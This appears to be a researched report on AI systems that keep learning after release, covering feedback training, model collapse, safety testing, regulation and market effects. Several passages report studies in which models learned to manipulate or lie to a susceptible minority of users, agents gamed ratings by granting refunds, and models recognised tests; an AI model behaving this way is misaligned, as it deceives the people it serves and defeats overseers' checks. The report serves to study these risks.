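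At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to such manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them and behaved well with everyone else.

A small minority of users can be enough to train a model to give them harmful encouragement. Suppose 98% of users reward only good advice and 2% reward only harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.98, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.02. A model that gives each group what it rewards earns 1.00, so training will favour this behaviour as long as the model can tell the groups apart, however small the second group is.

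An average over all users barely shows the harm. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Nobody knows the real share of susceptible users, but OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2% of them would be ten million.

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training material, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model before training often helped more. In the booking experiment, however, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of travelling instead. In the therapy and political experiments, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but training on the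 remaining borderline ones still produced openly harmful replies.

These experiments show what the training can produce under conditions chosen to test it, but not how often real users would reward such replies. The same behaviour appeared in other models of up to 27 billion weights, so it wasn't peculiar to Llama. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned to mislead real people judging their answers, though with less at stake.

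### Errors that real users notice

Real users can also correct mistakes that testing misses. OpenAI's tests and small trial failed to stop the sycophantic model, but two days of wide use exposed the problem. One reason is that real users can discover a mistake after the conversation ends. The simulated travellers' conversations lasted only two turns, so none of them found out that they had no ticket, but Williams and colleagues expect that real users would eventually discover such a lie. A provider could learn from a user's complaint if it could connect the complaint to the original conversation. But a traveller whom the assistant had talked out of a trip would be much less likely to complain.

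*WildFeedback* (2024) trained models using real conversations in which ChatGPT users expressed dissatisfaction. The small model Phi 3 improved from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests. But the training data for this result included answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, so the users' complaints alone don't explain the gain.

One version of Llama 3 was trained on WildFeedback, a dataset based on users' dissatisfaction, and another on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rates the answers. The WildFeedback version won 45.5% of comparisons between the two and lost 38.8%, which suggests that users' reactions contained information the AI's ratings missed. However, the test requests came from the same kind of conversations as the WildFeedback data, which gave that version an advantage.

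User complaints aren't always useful for improving a chatbot's answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined conversations in which users were unhappy with an answer. A scoring model rated the chatbot's next answer above its first in 74% of cases when it was given the user's complaint, but in only 29% when it wasn't. Users may therefore be asking for things that their first request didn't reveal. But when a stronger model wrote one answer using the complaint and another from scratch, the scoring model rated the one that used the complaint higher in only 44% of cases, even when it was given what the user had asked for.

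### Reactions only to what the system shows

Even honest feedback can mislead a learning system. For example, users can't react to a video that a recommendation system never showed them. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which the system trains on reactions to its own choices, becomes more confident in them and shows people an ever narrower range of content.

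Engineers at Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, report in *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) that their models tended to underestimate new images because they had little data on them. The system therefore showed those images less often, which left even fewer examples for the next round of training. Simply giving those examples more weight in training didn't solve the problem.

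Simulations and theory suggest that users' interests can narrow too. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found in simulations that training on reactions to earlier recommendations made users behave more alike without a matching gain in how much they benefited. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) found that when interests change in response to recommendations, a perfectly accurate system often pushes them to extremes quickly, because it keeps showing people what they already like. Both studies had to assume how interests work, since nobody can observe them directly.

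### Exploration and its price

The main remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing options that the system is unsure about in order to learn from the reactions. One common method adds a bonus to each option's estimated value, and the bonus shrinks as the system gathers evidence. Pinterest uses the formula

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \beta n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has shown the item, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus and $\beta$ how fast it shrinks.

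In a hypothetical case, an assistant can give two answers to a common question. Users accepted the first in 60% of 10,000 cases and the second in 5 of 10. If the assistant always chose the answer with the higher acceptance rate so far, it would never try the second again, even if that answer's long-run acceptance rate would be 70%. An exploration bonus with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ raises the second answer's score to 0.71 and the first's to 0.61, so the assistant tries the second again.

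If users really accept the second answer only half the time, the assistant will show it about 55 more times before it stops, and users will accept about five or six fewer answers as a result. If the second answer is better, users will accept about ten more answers in every 100 later uses. Because the losses come first, a short trial can make exploration look like a mistake.

Su and colleagues measured the benefit in live experiments on one of the largest short-video services. An ordinary trial divides only the users, so both groups choose from the same videos, and a video discovered by one group can spread to the other. To prevent this, they divided the videos as well. They reserved places for new and little-seen videos in one group's recommendations and left the other group's unchanged. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had received enough positive reactions.

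The number of videos that then received more than 100 further positive reactions within a week rose by 119%. Over three months, the number that passed each of several much higher thresholds, up to ten million reactions, rose by about 50%. In a separate test that removed videos at random, fewer users were satisfied as the choice became smaller. In a six-week test, the system explored when ranking videos, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

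These results support exploration, but Su and colleagues note that showing uncertain content often reduces engagement in the short term. In a one-month test, *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) found that reserving one place for new content had only a minor effect on short-term engagement, and that creators in the test group uploaded more.

Pinterest reduced the drawbacks of exploration by also correcting its models' bias against new images. For example, during training it randomly hid how popular an image had been, so the model had to rely more on the image itself. On one part of the service, such changes to the ranking model raised engagement with little-seen images by 18.5%, compared with 3.1% for the simple exploration bonus. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that Pinterest now shows new images 4.5 times as often as before. These are the company's own figures.

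All of these live tests involved recommendations. A chatbot has the same gap in its data, because users rate the reply they received and not the others the model could have written. Showing two answers side by side, which OpenAI does in some of its trials, is a limited form of exploration. Exploration is riskier for an agent, because an experimental change to a customer's accounts could do much more harm than a bad video recommendation, which wastes a few seconds. It therefore makes sense for agents to explore mainly in practice environments or on tasks they can easily undo.

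Users' habits also limit what the data covers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations over time, finds that people tend to keep using chatbots in the same ways and may not discover more useful tasks on their own. A provider that trained only on such conversations would get little evidence about tasks that users had not thought to give its model.

### When users repeat what the model told them

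A narrower range of answers can also change what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an assistant learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them. The users take this as independent support and become more confident. The assistant then learns from their greater confidence, so it and the users count the same evidence several times.

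In their mathematical model, $M$ users share one assistant. The assistant gives each user's opinion a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the assistant's opinion a weight $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

$$M\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But the result depends on how the assistant combines opinions. If it averages them, $\lambda_1$ is 1/100 and the product is $\lambda_2$, so the group finds the truth as long as users trust the assistant less than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

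They also used a language model to simulate 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an authority whose only information was their own beliefs. On one topic, opinions that started in two opposing camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. This outcome was likely, because the authority had no outside facts and the simulated people were told how much to trust it.

The evidence from deployed models comes from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after OpenAI released new GPT versions. In some cases, diversity rose over time instead. The drops fit the proposed loop, but a new version may also have attracted different users or encouraged different uses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warns that results from WildChat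 may not apply to the average chatbot user.

### Training on text that models wrote

A model's text can also return to its developer directly, when users publish it or paste it into a later conversation. Logs of agents' work consist mostly of text written by the model. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a problem they called model collapse. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that repeated training on model output can make later models cover less of the original range of data.

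Rare material is especially likely to disappear when models train on other models' output. If 1% of a model's sentences contain a certain word, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 sentences won't contain it. A new model trained only on that sample would never learn the word, and neither would later models trained only on its output.

Keeping the original data changes the outcome a great deal. Imagine that each generation of a model has to learn just one average, from $n$ examples that vary around it with variance $\sigma^2$. The first generation uses real examples, and each later generation produces $n$ new ones from what it has learned. If the new examples replace the old, every generation adds its own random error, and after $k$ generations the expected squared error is

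$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the developer instead adds each new batch to all the earlier ones, batch $j$ is only one part in $j$ of the total. Its random error therefore counts for less and less, and the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right).$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its original size if new data replaces the old, and about 1.6 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times its original size, even though real examples eventually become a tiny share of the data.

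*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) responded to the original result by reporting that collapse no longer occurred when models trained on accumulated real and synthetic data. Later work qualified both findings. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

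*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which seems to contradict the case for accumulation. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* found the word used for at least four different phenomena in the literature, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to a few types. In the example of the average, accumulation keeps error from growing without limit but still leaves more error than real data alone. This counts as collapse if the word covers any lasting loss of quality.

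### Checking the text before training on it

In the experiments described earlier, training on a model's own attempts caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This training differs from the kind that leads to model collapse because a reward or a better-informed teacher added new information, while copying unchecked output adds none.

Checking synthetic text before training on it can help a great deal. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data and sometimes better than a full set of human-written data. Records of use often come with a check of this kind, such as a test that a program passed or a correction from an accountant. A user's approval is a weaker check, because if people approve of flattery, selecting the answers they liked will fill the next training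 set with it.

Checking synthetic examples against too narrow a reference can also speed up the loss of diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies organisations that have little data of their own and keep only the synthetic examples that resemble it. This selection removes the variety that later models need. A firm that trains a private copy of a model on its own records could have this problem. The study found much less collapse when examples were checked against a broader reference that no single organisation holds.

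*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels showing which examples are correct. A provider may meet all three conditions for a coding agent's logs, but it has much less control over text from the web. The collapse results come from mathematics and from models that researchers trained to study the problem, and they don't document a deployed chatbot collapsing this way.

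## Testing and regulating a system that changes after release

A safety test is evidence about the version of a system that was tested. Suppose a company tests its coding assistant on Monday morning and then trains it on users' reactions every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer. By Friday morning, users could be working with the 19th version since the test. Monday's result is still some evidence about that version, because each update is small, but it gets weaker with every update.

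Local updates increase the number of versions. If 1,000 firms each retrain a private adapter every week, they produce 52,000 new versions a year. Even two firms with identical weights can get different behaviour if their assistants have different notes.

Testing a single version properly takes many trials. If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

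$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Repeating this for 52,000 versions would take 156 million tests, and the results would hold only for requests like those in the tests.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Later training can weaken those refusals, much as catastrophic forgetting damages other skills. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that this can happen even when nobody intends it. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, made models less safe.

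Researchers still disagree about why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that the training disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. Earlier studies attributed the problem to a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings, or the shape of the error surface around the original weights. If a few examples are the cause, a developer could filter them out, but filtering won't help much if almost any training disrupts the mechanism.

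*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to comply with harmless requests it initially refuses also makes it comply with harmful ones. The training data pairs the harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers, and a deployed assistant could easily collect such data. For example, an assistant might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen program until the user points out that this is a normal computing term. The correction is right, but training on a thousand correct ones like it might make the assistant less willing to refuse any request, including harmful ones.

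### Agents that became less safe with experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in self-improving agents by testing ones that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. In the workflow experiment, software searched for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems, and selected one that generates three answers and combines or chooses among them. Both experiments then tested whether the agent would write harmful code on request. Each cell in the table gives the share of requests the agent refused, followed by the share for which it produced harmful code.

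| What changed | Before | After | After, with a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% / 0.6% | 54.4% / 20.6% | 66.9% / 13.1% |
| Workflow | 36.3% / 54.4% | 5.6% / 83.1% | 13.1% / 77.5% |

The agent's notes were about fixing bugs, and its weights never changed. An inspector who tested the model without its notes would still have found that it refused 99.4% of the requests. The narrow definition of continual learning, which covers only changes to weights, therefore excludes a change that safety testers need to catch.

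In the memory experiment, the agent was instructed to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. In the workflow experiment, the step that chose among answers was instructed to pay attention to safety, because it had tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

Safety declined at different speeds depending on whether the agent changed its weights or its memory. When a small model trained on programming tasks it had set itself, its safety score gradually fell over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent with memory behaved well for about 50 rounds, then suddenly got much worse after it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

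Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented histories in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback. With these histories in memory, the models chose an action that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when they had no memory. Because the histories were invented, the result doesn't show how often real work produces such misleading histories.

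One test of agents that build their own tools used 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent first did something harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive, and then faced a similar task with a trap, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, the tool was insecure from the start. In the other failures, the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

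### What developers can do, and what it costs

Automatic tests can run before every release, even if releases come every five hours. But they catch only what someone thought to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Expert testers can find more, but they need days or weeks. A reasonable compromise is to run automatic tests on every update and have experts review the system at longer intervals.

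The company also needs to compare each new version with a fixed reference, not just with the previous one. If its alarm goes off only when the refusal rate falls by more than half a percentage point in one update, 20 updates could lower the rate by ten points without setting it off.

A staged rollout, in which a company gives an update to a few users first, works poorly for catching rare failures. Suppose a product has a million sessions a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. In five hours, that version handles about 2,100 sessions, so a failure that affects one session in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing. If the company waits ten days, the chance rises to 63%, but by then the records are too old for on-policy training.

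Rolling back to an old checkpoint removes the bad lesson, but also every good one learned since. It also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as paying refunds. Deleting only the note responsible loses far less, if the company can find it.

That requires records of which checkpoint, adapter and notes each session used. Shao and colleagues could trace the service agent's collapse to one refund because they had logs of every round. In a real product, such logs would contain customers' information. Keeping old notes for investigators also conflicts with deleting them when they expire or a user asks.

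A provider can also keep sampling the live system's behaviour, but few ordinary conversations contain dangerous requests. If one conversation in 10,000 includes such a request and the model wrongly complies with a fifth of them, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Sending test requests to the live system is much more efficient, but models can sometimes recognise a test, as Composer sometimes recognises a simulation.

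Outside assessors have begun to examine models before release as well. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Assessors get access to some checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, but less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for only four months, though that lets it follow a model through several versions.

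### Changing a model without changing its file

A developer can also limit what an update can change. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *In-Cell Learning*, and claim that loss of certification, rather than computing time, is what limits continual learning in deployment. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. All of these apply to one exact file, which ordinary training replaces.

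Their method relies on rounding. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 values, which takes four bits. If neighbouring values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, every number between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20. Training could therefore move a weight from 0.20 to 0.24, which changes the model's behaviour, and rounding would still recover the released value. The method trains each weight $w_i$ in the form

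$$w_i = \hat{w}_i + M_i \tanh\!\left(s\,(BA^{\top})_i\right),$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the released value, $M_i$ is a distance that keeps the weight within its rounding interval, $BA^{\top}$ is a small trained adapter and $s$ is a scaling factor. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, training can't push a weight out of its interval. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model exactly.

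Liu, Lu and colleagues taught published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models 83% to 99% of a set of real facts this way. But the room within the intervals runs out. In one run with an eight-billion-weight model, recall of newly taught material fell from 76% on the first task to 38% on the sixth. The developer can make more room by rounding the updated weights to new stored values, but this creates a new file that needs its own certification.

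The method preserves the certified file, but users get the updated model. Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the original tests remain valid for the updated model. Over one cycle of six tasks, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. Staying within the intervals also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. In one experiment, they forced a failed update back into the intervals, so every weight still rounded to its released value, but the model's perplexity was about two million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the working models they tested scored below 30.

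The method therefore makes rollback exact and auditing easier, but the developer still has to test each update. Certification could be the main constraint for a hospital system that needs official approval, but it probably isn't for a company like Cursor, which releases new versions after running its own tests.

### Planned and unplanned changes in European law

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn, but they mainly cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring, lending or medical care. These systems need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical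 documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point.

A provider can't know in advance what its system will learn from users, but it can write a plan that specifies how the system will learn, which data it may use and how much its performance may change. The more learning the plan allows, the less the first assessment shows about the system that people will eventually use.

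Article 15(4) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This fits the lender whose high interest rates cause some of the defaults it predicted, if its system then learns from those defaults. It fits less well when the problem is a badly chosen reward, as when Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing code. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, and Recital 155 gives the risks of continued learning as one reason.

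Some ordinary updates are hard to classify. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software's accuracy for each demographic group may change. In another example, a hospital's software for estimating surgical risk gets an update covered by its plan. Two other systems use its scores, one to advise on anaesthesia and one to monitor for complications, and both may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested. The combination may have become less safe even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

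The Act's rules could cover external memory as well as weights, because they apply to whole systems. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition of an AI system, which includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and doesn't limit adaptiveness to changes in weights. CERRE also points out that the retailer could alter its software's risks just by changing the scoring settings, without new code or training data. By the same reasoning, if notes in a hiring agent's memory change how it ranks applicants, that could count as a substantial modification, although neither the definition nor Article 43 mentions notes.

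General-purpose assistants mostly fall outside these rules, and they usually have no first assessment to compare a new version with. A firm that turns one into a hiring tool may become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The high-risk rules won't apply until late 2027 or 2028, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. The package also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still has the older wording.

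### Medical devices and frontier models in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan for software that reads chest X-rays might allow retraining on new images, provided the software still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed test set.

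These plans clearly cover weight updates, whether the manufacturer makes them by hand or the device makes them automatically. They can also cover local updates that differ between hospitals. The guidance is mainly about retrained models, so it would not fit an agent's written memory well, though a manufacturer could try to describe that memory as a planned change to the device's software.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. A large update to a model's weights could therefore require a report, but a developer might decide that each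 of several hundred small updates doesn't. The duty applies to models, so new notes stored outside the model would probably not require a report.

Reports also depend on the developer's good faith. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that mandatory risk reports would be hard to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for the California law separate from its own safety policy.

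### Public release before a model helps build its successor

Another proposal would require a model to be in public use before a company could use it for AI research. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, published by The Straits Times on 30 November 2026, reported that Amodei wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Two days after the report, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposed that the model should also be publicly available for at least 90 days before such use.

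Patel argues that building the next generation of AI is the most dangerous job a company could give a model, so safeguards too weak for public release are also too weak for that job. For example, a company whose monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon shouldn't trust them to notice agents tampering with a successor's training data. He also expects companies to keep their best models private for longer as AI research speeds up, because a release takes a lot of work and may provoke a political reaction. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage from Patel's essay citing a leaked investor letter, which put Anthropic's own share of all Claude use at about a third, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

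Public release would expose a model to far more situations than internal testers can invent. But AdamYedidia, who supports the proposal overall, doubts that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for self-improvement. Patel would let companies make the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so its users would never test it on that research, which is the use that worries him most.

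Internal and external use also carry somewhat different dangers. Outsiders are more likely than a company's own researchers to try to trick a model into helping them build a weapon. A model that outsiders can trick might still do honest work inside the company, so weak protection against misuse doesn't prove that the model would sabotage its successor. Patel's argument is stronger for monitoring, which a company needs in both cases.

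Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its 14-day wait, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. A public release would give the wait a start date that outsiders could check, but inspectors would need access to the company's systems to confirm that it wasn't already using the model for research.

The 90-day waiting period is harder to apply to a model that keeps learning. If every update restarted the period, the company would have to freeze the model for three months before using it to build a successor. If updates didn't restart it, a model updated every five hours could be 432 versions past the one first released to the public by the time the period ended. A rule could restart the period only after a substantial modification, but regulators would then need a definition of "substantial" that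 developers couldn't get around by making many small changes.

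## Market evidence on whether more use produces a lasting lead

In theory, a lead in usage keeps growing only if extra data greatly improves a product and customers respond strongly to the improvement. Economists have measured both effects for web search, where engines have learned from their users' clicks for more than two decades. There is much less evidence on AI models.

### Common and rare searches

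When many people search for the same thing and click on the same page, a search engine can put that page first for the next person. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, so it collects far more data on searches and clicks than its rivals. But its algorithm or its index of web pages could also make its results better, so its market share alone doesn't show how much the data matters.

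*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) examines hundreds of billions of searches on two large engines. It measures quality by the click-through rate, or how often users click on the results. Queries with many past clicks had a rate around 20% higher than queries with few, but popular queries may be easier to answer. For queries that were fairly new to the engines, the rate rose by only about two percentage points over the first 1,000 clicks, so most of the original difference probably came from the queries themselves. Two points could still matter to a newcomer. If its rate starts at 60% and the established engines reach 70%, two points would close a fifth of the gap.

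A cleaner test would keep the queries and the algorithm fixed and change only the data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues ran such a test in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, and reported it in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries using all of its click records, and again using 11 smaller shares of them, down to 0.1%. Assessors rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which engine had produced them.

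For common queries, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and was by then similar to Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones. Cliqz's users entered each rare query about once a week, but together these queries made up 74% of all searches in the data. Many of them may not be rare at Google, which has far more users.

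Klein and colleagues may exaggerate the importance of data for rare queries because of how they reduced it. They multiplied the number of clicks on each page by the share of data they were keeping, then rounded down. When they kept half the data, a page with 1,000 clicks kept 500, but a page with one click always lost it. If they had removed half the records at random, that click would have had an even chance of surviving. On the other hand, Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, and retraining would probably have made the results worse. The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz, which announced its closure shortly afterwards, would have matched Google with Google's data.

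How quickly a search engine improves also depends on how much data it has about each user. *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020) found that Yahoo's results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer search histories for those people. An equally good rival with as many users but shorter histories might therefore improve more slowly. The gains from extra searches were modest. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the published version of the Yahoo study, going from 1 to 5,000 searches raised the click-through rate by three to five percentage points.

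### Whether users follow quality

Better results help a search engine gain users only if people notice the difference and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Nearly all used Google at the start.

When the researchers asked Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered other users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. After the two weeks, a third of those who had switched chose to keep Bing. In the exit survey, two thirds of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

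For some of the people paid to try Bing, the extension reversed the order of its results, so the most relevant ones came last. These users rated Bing's results lower, but its market share in this group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. This drop is too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment, though the data would also fit a drop of up to nine points.

Allcott and colleagues then used Bing's internal records to estimate how much Bing would gain from having Google's data. They looked at new queries and counted only the change in click-through rate that they could attribute to a different top result. They estimated that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Bing has about 11% of the market they studied, so having Google's data would increase its data roughly ninefold, or a little over three doublings. Each doubling added a roughly constant amount,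 which works out to about 0.4 percentage points.

Finally, they simulated the market under different policies, allowing quality to change as each engine gained or lost data.

| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Users pay attention, judge quality correctly and can switch at no cost | 75.7% |
| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% |
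| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |

The feedback loop had little effect. When something else shifted market share, the resulting change in data and quality shifted it further by only about a hundredth of the original amount. For a lead to grow without limit, each shift would have to cause another at least as large.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, because it depends on strong assumptions and treats new queries as a guide to all queries. It also covers only desktop searches on Google and Bing. Three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google on litigation.

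Klein and colleagues want large search engines to share their data, while Allcott and colleagues expect a sharing rule to have little effect. Their measurements conflict less than these positions suggest, because Bing already has far more data than Cliqz had. If each doubling of data brings the same improvement, an engine with a thousandth of Bing's data is ten doublings behind Bing and 13 behind Google. Sharing could therefore help such an engine much more than it would help Bing. Klein and colleagues still think shared data would be necessary but not sufficient for real competition, since Google also has a strong brand and pays to be the default on many devices.

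Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but the global market shares of search engines barely changed over the following year and a half. Klein and colleagues present this as a sign that data matters more than algorithms. It is equally consistent with users hardly responding to quality, in which case a better algorithm wouldn't win many of them over.

### More history or more products

Amazon can get more data for forecasting product demand by observing a product for longer or by observing more products. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2018), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues compared the two using the company's sales data. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, with diminishing returns. Adding more products to the same category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions.

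This was not what statistical theory had led them to expect. In the theory they cite, forecast errors shrink in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $N$ is the number of products and $T$ the number of periods for which each has been on sale. Quadrupling either number should halve its part of the error. In practice, only $T$ helped. Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years for reasons that neither number explains, which Bajari and colleagues attribute to new models and better technology.

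If AI assistants learned the way Amazon's forecasting system did, a provider with many customers would have little advantage in serving a new one, but it would get better at serving each customer the longer they stayed. Language models probably transfer more from one task to another than Amazon's system did, so pooling data across customers may help them more than this comparison suggests. Still, Amazon's case shows that a firm can have an enormous amount of data and gain little from most of it.

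### Frequent changes at the top

The lead changes hands far more often in AI models than in web search. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines the results of many tests into one score for general ability. The top place on it changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. The developer of an open model often can't see how people use it, because users can run it on their own computers. A company can therefore get close to the frontier without the most interaction data.

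Dwarkesh Patel expects competition to remain fierce even once models learn from their work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that earlier supposed flywheels, including data from chatbot users, have done little to weaken competition. He suspects that leads disappear because companies poach one another's staff, hear rumours and reverse-engineer one another's products. He expects rivals to copy early versions of continual learning soon after trying them, and to improve on them. But if a company suddenly released a complete solution, he thinks it would be "game set match", a phrase he takes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

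Patel also expects diminishing returns from deployment. If a company put copies of a model to work as consultants, each of the first thousand would learn a great deal and each of the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. The Cliqz experiment gives some reason to think it might. Extra data soon stopped helping with common queries, but most searches were for something rare. If consulting is similar, even a very large provider could keep meeting problems that its smaller rivals have never seen.

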